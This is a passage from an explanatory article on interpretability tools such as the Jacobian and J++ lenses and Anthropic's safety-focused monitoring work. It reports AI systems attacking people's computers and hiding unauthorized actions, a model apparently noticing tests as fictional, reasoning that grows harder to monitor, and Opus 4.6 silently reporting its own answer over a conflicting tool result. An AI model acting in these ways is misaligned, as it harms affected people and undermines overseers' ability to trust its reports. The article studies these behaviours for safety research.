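lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

J is the averaged Jacobian, computed here from 1,000 texts. It covers effects on the current token and all later ones. The norm function rescales the result, W is the model's own table for turning the stream into word scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

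When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes listed "fake" and "fictional". Ablating the directions for these words could make the model show harmful behaviour it had not shown before. This is stronger evidence than a list of words alone, because it shows that the directions affected the model's behaviour.

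The lens is a fixed calculation, so it can't fabricate an explanation as a verbalizer can, but readers still have to interpret the words it lists. "Trick" could mean that the model is planning a trick or that it has noticed one. The basic version also can't list a concept that takes more than one token to write, and its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model.

*J lens a failed replication on gpt 2* compared the Jacobian lens with the older logit lens, which leaves out the Jacobian and applies the model's final word-scoring step directly to the middle layers. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The Jacobian lens therefore isn't better for every model, but this doesn't refute Anthropic's results on Sonnet 4.5, which is far larger and newer than GPT-2. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*,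 which Anthropic requested, predicts that the lens will be useful in practice, for example to suggest explanations of strange behaviour, but limited.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts the snapshots at each layer into groups, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. These weights mostly discard the groups that give poor results. The combined Jacobian is still one table per layer, so researchers can use it exactly like the original. In their preliminary tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

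### Knowing the contents without the mechanism

These tools fit a change in the goals of Anthropic's interpretability team. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that over the previous year the team had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to hide unauthorized actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative, in Claude and in other models. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

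Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, but Lindsey says the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Natural language autoencoders also require a lot of computation because they write about 500 tokens for each snapshot of activity. At that rate, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens.

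A translation can describe what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. In one test during the Opus 4.6 audit, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, and researchers had rigged the model's calculation tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Translations of its internal activity suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. To find out why it reported that answer, the researchers needed an attribution graph, which showed that the model gave more weight to its earlier answer than to the tool's result.

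This may be enough for an investigator who wants to know whether the model was lying about the tool, but it doesn't explain how Opus 4.6 arrived at 491. A perfect translation of a snapshot taken while a model adds 36 and 59 might mention a sum near 92 and a last digit of 5, but researchers would have to trace the connections to discover that the model had computed the two along separate paths.
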